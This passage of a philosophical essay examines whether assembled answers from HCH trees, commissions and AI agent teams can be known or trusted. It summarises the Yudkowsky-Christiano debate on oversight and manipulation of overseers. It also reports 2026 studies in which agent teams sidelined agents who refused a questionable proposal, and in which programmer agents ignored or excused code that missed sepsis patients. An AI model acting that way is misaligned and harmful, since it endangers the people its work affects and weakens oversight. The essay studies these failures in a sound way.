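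The groups may still have known their original answers, just as a doctor who is wrong about a patient's allergies can still know that the patient's wrist is broken. That depends on whether the false statements were among the grounds for the answer. Wan and colleagues found false statements in about 14 to 19 percent of the explanations that two of the models gave for correct answers. Those answers were correct although part of the reasoning behind them was false, like the position on the chart after two sailors' errors had cancelled out.

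## Whether trusting an assembled answer requires someone who knows it

A person who gets an answer from a crew, a commission or an HCH tree usually can't check it, and may not be able to tell whether anyone in the group knows it. Philosophers of testimony disagree about whether anyone needs to know it. Some think people can learn something from a speaker only if the speaker knows it. Others think the statement only has to be reliably connected to the truth.

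### Passing knowledge on, or just saying what is true

On the transmission view, a speaker can pass on knowledge through testimony only if they have it, and the first speaker in the chain must have got it from another source, such as eyesight or reasoning. Robert Audi, quoted in Carter and Nickel's *On Testimony and Transmission*, writes, "I cannot (testimonially) give you knowledge that p without knowing that p." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* traces part of the view's appeal to a comparison with memory. You can't remember something today that you never knew before, so perhaps you can't learn something from a speaker who never knew it.

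Lackey's best-known counterexample is Stella, a fourth-grade teacher and devout creationist. Stella admits the evidence for evolution is overwhelming, but she rejects evolution on faith and doesn't want to impose her faith on her pupils. She prepares a lesson from reliable library books and tells the class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The pupils believe her, and it would be strange to deny that they know it, since pupils elsewhere would know it after the same lesson. But Stella doesn't know it, because she doesn't believe it.

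Faulkner replies that Stella passed on what other people knew, since biologists further back in the chain knew about *Homo erectus*. Carter and Nickel therefore describe a chain in which nobody knows the fact being passed on. In their example, a theory predicts a particle whose existence would refute a religious belief held by three brilliant physicists. One of them observes the particle and submits a paper to *Nature*, which sends it to the other two, who repeat the experiment and confirm the result. None of the three believes that the particle exists, and neither does Stella, who now teaches the result to a high-school physics class. The class still seems to learn that it exists.

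Tyler Burge answers that in such cases the knowledge "resides, collectively" in the chain. He points out that groups often produce mathematical proofs and scientific explanations that no individual fully controls. If he is right, the physicists and Stella together know something that none of them knows individually. Carter and Nickel worry that this answer is dogmatic unless there is an independent reason to think the knowledge must be somewhere in the chain. They note that people can learn from an instrument that displays its readings in words, without our having to say that the instrument knows anything.

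Audi has a different objection. If the pupils rely on Stella alone, they don't know what she tells them, because she would teach whatever the school required, true or not. If they also have reason to think the school's teachers say only what is true, they do know it, but not purely by testimony. Carter and Nickel reply that hardly any classroom knowledge would then count as testimonial. The objection doesn't matter to someone deciding whether to trust an answer, because pupils with good reason to trust the school know about *Homo erectus* whether or not we call their knowledge testimonial.

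The same is true of the ledger that Helen's copies can't read. In another of Carter and Nickel's examples, Rupert has lost his voice, so his eight-year-old son Ian phones the internet company and repeats its instructions aloud without understanding them. Defenders of the transmission view can say that Ian only relays words and that Rupert learns from the company. Like Ian, each copy passes on something it doesn't understand, but there is no source like the company that does understand it. On the transmission view, an accountant who reads the tree's marks therefore can't learn the total by testimony, though she could still learn it as she would from a calculator.

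### Groups that say more than they know

Lackey concludes that people learn from one another's words rather than from what the speakers know. In *on testimony*, she told Marshall that a group can testify to something even though none of its members would. This can happen when members each enter data into a system that combines it, and a spokesperson announces a result that no member was aware of. But she holds that a group knows something only if some of its relevant members know it.

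Together, these views imply that a group can teach people something it doesn't know. Suppose someone publishes the total of the unreadable ledger. An accountant who understands the marks, and has good reason to trust them, can then know that the ledger totals 92. On Lackey's account, the tree doesn't know this because no copy does. Her objections to group knowledge are therefore no reason to distrust a group's answers.

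In a more realistic example, members of the UN Population Commission divided the work on a 2002 report covering 12 social and economic indicators. Suppose the report says that the population has risen in North America, stayed the same in Central America and fallen in South America. If each member had studied only one region, none of them would have had good reason to believe the whole statement before the report came out. Lackey holds that readers can learn it because the commission's statement is reliable.

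Faulkner offers a rival account in *Collective Testimony and Collective Knowledge* (2018). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary, he holds that readers can gain knowledge from a group only if the group has or can access a body of justification for what it says. He doesn't think this gives the group a mind. Hardwig, by contrast, argues that if groups can testify, we should accept that they can know and believe things too.

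Lackey and Faulkner seem to disagree about whether readers can learn from a commission's report if its computer deletes all the figures after printing it. On Lackey's view they can, because the statement is as reliable as before. Faulkner's view apparently implies that they can't, since the commission can no longer access its justification. Lackey's answer is easier to accept, because people often learn from a witness who has forgotten how she found something out. But readers still have good reason to want the commission to keep its figures, even if they could gain knowledge without them, because the commission could then find its mistakes later.

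### What someone who grasps the whole can do

Lackey thinks that experts owe people more than a true statement from a reliable source. She imagines Matilda, a cancer specialist, whose student Nancy reviewed test results for a patient named Derek on Matilda's day off. Nancy has time to tell Matilda only that Derek has pancreatic cancer. Lackey thinks Matilda now knows this but shouldn't simply tell Derek, because a specialist should be able to explain the diagnosis at least in part.

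Bird and Hills (2024), in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge*, reply that science couldn't work under such a rule. In one of their examples, a physicist called Fabiola divides a problem between two teams. One shows by experiment that p is true, and the other proves that if p is true, so is q. The proof is so long that the second team splits into smaller groups to produce and check it. Fabiola announces q without having examined either result. Checking everything herself would take weeks, and she would probably do it less reliably than the teams did.

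Fabiola is much like the root of an HCH tree, though she chose her teams for their expertise and can help when they get stuck. Bird and Hills also suggest that people disagree about Matilda because a patient who pays a specialist expects that specialist's own judgment, while a patient in a public health service may trust the service as a whole and not mind who read the scan.

Derek may still ask how large the tumour is. Matilda can then ask Nancy, and a root can ask new copies a follow-up question in the same way. The copy that read page 1 of the ledger is gone, but another can read the page again. If someone asks which page the total depends on most, a copy can compare the page totals, provided the tree has kept them. So the tree can answer follow-up questions whose answers no copy knew in advance, as long as it has records and time.

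A contradiction that nobody is looking for is harder for a tree to notice. Suppose pages 2 and 8 both record the same payment. Someone who read the whole ledger might spot this by chance, but no leaf in the tree sees both pages. The root could have copies compare every pair of pages, which takes 36 comparisons for nine pages and 4,950 for a hundred. But some contradictions show up only when three pages are read together, and a hundred pages contain 161,700 sets of three. The root could instead have the copies sort the payments by invoice number, which would put duplicates next to each other, but only if it had already thought to look for duplicate payments.

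This is the best reason for wanting someone who understands the whole, and it fits Ought's finding that judges who each saw one step often missed the flaw in an argument. The reason isn't decisive, because a single reader of a very long ledger would also forget page 2 before reaching page 8.

Retracting a claim can take little understanding. A car manufacturer that discovers a batch of faulty brakes looks up which cars have them and writes to the owners, and the clerk who sends the letters needn't know how brakes work. An HCH tree could similarly record which answers depended on which page totals, and warn people when a copy finds that one of the totals was wrong. To do this, the tree would have to run as a permanent service, rather than stop after one answer, and keep a list of the people who had relied on it.

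Holding someone responsible is different again, because the person we blame need not be the one who knows. On Lackey's view, we can blame a company for what it should have known, even if no employee knew it. If a tree's total is wrong because a leaf didn't mention a smudged figure, the people who set up the tree without any way of reporting smudges are better candidates for blame than Helen's copies. With commercial AI agents, it may be unclear who those people are. Anita Srinivasan (2026) argues that the liability rules now being written assume a single agent, while in practice one agent often gives parts of a job to agents that other companies built.

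Having someone to blame also doesn't make a statement better supported. Some philosophers think that when a speaker tells you something, their vouching for it gives you a special reason to believe it. Lackey objects with an example in which Evelyn overhears your friend telling you that the ice cream shop is open. Your friend has vouched for it only to you, but if you and Evelyn know your friend equally well, she has as much reason to believe it as you do, though you may have more right to complain if the shop is shut.

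### The "Chinese Room Bureaucracy"

In 2018 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published a long criticism of the idea that an HCH tree can be trusted because every copy in it means well. He included Christiano's replies and allowed that he might have misunderstood Christiano's plan. In an earlier conversation, Christiano had described people who each live for one day and pass around other people's phone numbers, without any of them knowing the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in a language he can't read.

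Yudkowsky thinks that Searle's Chinese room as a whole could understand Chinese even though the man inside doesn't. If so, the parts of a system can all share a feature that the whole lacks, such as not understanding Chinese, and Yudkowsky argues that the same is true of good intentions. The man's taste in food can't influence what the room orders at a restaurant, because he doesn't know that it is ordering. Likewise, if many kind people each carried out one step of a computation, their kindness would not affect its purpose. Letting them depart from the rules wouldn't help, because they couldn't tell whether a change would do good or harm.

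Christiano replied that he wasn't arguing that a system made of well-meaning parts must be well-meaning. In his view, AI systems come to have harmful aims because of particular optimisation pressures, as when a search for whatever scores highest finds something that scores well and does harm. His plan was to start with weak agents that don't search this way, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing such a search, and repeat the process.

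Yudkowsky doubted that people who each work for a day could produce anything very advanced this way. He asked how people who start the day knowing only arithmetic, and can learn algebra by evening, would invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that depends on calculus and that no everyday comparison explains well enough for an engineer to use. He thought they could do it only by carrying out the steps of an intelligent program that none of them understood. Christiano proposed settling the matter by experiment, though not with this example, because inventing new algorithms was then far beyond machine learning. He wanted Yudkowsky to say first what he expected to fail.

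They also disagreed about AlphaGo, which Christiano had offered as a model for his plan. AlphaGo is a program that searches through possible moves in the game of Go, learns to imitate the results of its search, and then uses what it learned to search better. Yudkowsky answered that AlphaGo improves because the rules of Go determine who has won, whereas the people in a bureaucracy have only their own judgment of how well it is doing. Christiano agreed that a tree couldn't do better than one person with unlimited time to think, but he expected that even people with little time would eventually reach good enough answers.

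Yudkowsky then imagined a tree that runs a search for whatever its members approve of most. He expected that a search much cleverer than the members would find ways to manipulate them. Christiano "definitely" agreed that well-meaning agents can carry out a search with harmful aims, and said that his plan works only if they can add ability without running such a search. He thought the underlying disagreement was about how far people can break intellectual work into parts.

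The rest of the exchange was about the model that would imitate the tree. Yudkowsky accepted that an exact imitation of a good person would be as good as that person. But he thought only an extremely powerful AI could produce one, and that such an AI would be dangerous before anyone had made it safe. He also thought a less exact imitation might have harmful features that testers would miss. For example, it is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to check that it isn't also using the computer's memory to send phone signals. Christiano agreed that exact imitation wasn't plausible and said he wasn't relying on it. He hoped that a more capable overseer could examine each new model's reasoning, and that researchers could find the situations in which a model was likely to behave badly. He said that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced his approach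 was doomed.

Yudkowsky concluded that the plan couldn't produce a powerful and safe AI unless people already had one, though he recommended funding Christiano generously. Christiano called the difficulties legitimate and said rival approaches faced most of them too.

Yudkowsky is right that good intentions don't automatically carry over from the parts to the whole, and Christiano never said that they did. They still disagree about whether the copies can tell when they are helping a harmful search. No copy needs to know the tree's final answer to tell this. Copies adding up the readable ledger can see that they are doing sums even if they never learn the total, but copies following the rulebook on the unreadable ledger can't, and they could be doing anything. Knowledge also isn't enough for trust, because if the room as a whole understands Chinese and has its own aims, it may know the answer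 to a question and give a false one.

### AI teams in which nobody checks

Recent experiments with AI agents provide some of the evidence that Christiano asked for, though they did not use HCH trees. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents running on the same model. Across 12 tasks in consulting and software, the teams did better on business goals but kept less closely to the ethical guidelines the developer had trained the model to follow. Agents working on narrow parts of a task lost sight of limits that applied to the whole. In the consulting tasks, when some agents refused to take part in a questionable proposal, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. With one model, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams for ethics on a seven-point scale, and still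 2.27 points higher after the researchers excluded every refusal.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. In their main test, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and missing a case is fatal. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95 percent of the cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. They couldn't meet both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching the required 27 would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, even with no false alarms.

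The team had a manager, who divided up the job, and eight programmers, who couldn't contact one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and five points or less for the other two models.

Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. The researchers then compared several arrangements with the ordinary team and calculated how much of each improvement remained after allowing for these three behaviours:

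| Arrangement | Extra share of sepsis cases caught | Extra share after allowing for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points | 3.2 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 6.4 points |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 points | 14.4 points |
| Team with both document and lead | 31.8 points | 12.0 points |

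The safety lead was one of the programmers, who was responsible for the safety of the finished program and allowed to change any part of it. The manager wrote the safety document, which set out the safety requirements, before dividing up the work. The document seems to have made the programmers more cautious without making them check more. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when their instructions emphasised safety.

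The sepsis results fit the idea that responsibility becomes diluted in a team, but they don't prove it. The model that labelled the transcripts knew how each run had turned out, which could have influenced its labels even though it had to support each one with a quotation. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one of the five models. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, so the sepsis result doesn't show that more capable models generally make worse teams.

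When no agent ran the finished program, the team was ignorant in a way that Lackey says groups can be blamed for, because any programmer could have run it and found the missed cases. In other runs, an agent noticed the harm but ignored it, made excuses for it or left it to someone else, so that agent's knowledge did not make patients safer. The lead had both the job of checking the program and the authority to act. Checking it required counting the patients the program missed, but not necessarily understanding how all eight parts worked.

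The experiment is therefore better evidence for putting someone in charge of checking the whole than for requiring that someone know the answer and all its grounds. It doesn't bear directly on whether a team can know what no member knows, because the researchers scored the agents' choice between lives and money rather than what anyone knew. An HCH tree could likewise assign some copies to test finished answers, if a copy has enough time to run the test.

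### Known, reliable, or trusted for a reason

Three questions about an assembled answer are easy to confuse. Does anyone, or the group itself, know it? Is the process that produced it reliable? Do you have good reason to think the process is reliable?

Lackey describes a reliable source that the reader has no reason to trust. On a walk, you see an alien drop what looks like a diary in English. You read in it that tigers have eaten some of the inhabitants of the writer's planet, which is true, and the writer is reliable. But for all you know, aliens write fiction in diaries or use "not" to mean "yes", so you shouldn't believe it. In another of her examples, the hearer has good reason to trust an unreliable source. A friend whose judgment is usually excellent assures you that a certain man is an authority on wild birds. The man is in fact incompetent, and although he correctly tells you that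 albatrosses have the largest wingspan of any wild bird, he says so only because he wishes it were true.

| Case | Does anyone in the chain know it? | Is the source reliable? | Does the hearer have reason to trust it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The captain hears the ship's position | yes | yes | yes |
| Stella's class hears about the particle | no | yes | yes |
| You read the alien's diary | presumably | yes | no |
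| You hear about albatrosses | no | no | yes |

Lackey holds that a hearer needs both a reliable source and a reason to trust it. Stella's class meets both conditions, so it can learn about the particle even though nobody before it knew that the particle exists. A strict reliabilist would require only the reliable source. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) agree with reliabilists that an AI system's output can be justified without the system understanding it, if the system reliably tracks the truth. But they also want AI systems to demonstrate their competence and make claims that people can test, which would give users a reason to trust the systems.

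People can have reason to trust a group without knowing its members. Tollefsen argues in *Group testimony* (2007) that people can monitor whether a group is trustworthy and competent without checking each member. Newspaper readers do this when they remember how often a paper has printed corrections. An accountant could similarly test an HCH tree by giving it ledgers whose totals she already knows.

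Such a record can mislead her if the ledgers she tests are shorter than the ones she cares about. An unchecked tree of 1,000 copies, each right 99.9 percent of the time, is right overall only 37 percent of the time. A tree of thirteen such copies is right 98.7 percent of the time and has about an even chance of getting through 50 test ledgers without an error. To have good reason to trust the larger tree, the accountant must test it on ledgers as long as the ones she cares about, or find out how often a single copy makes a mistake and calculate the tree's reliability from that.
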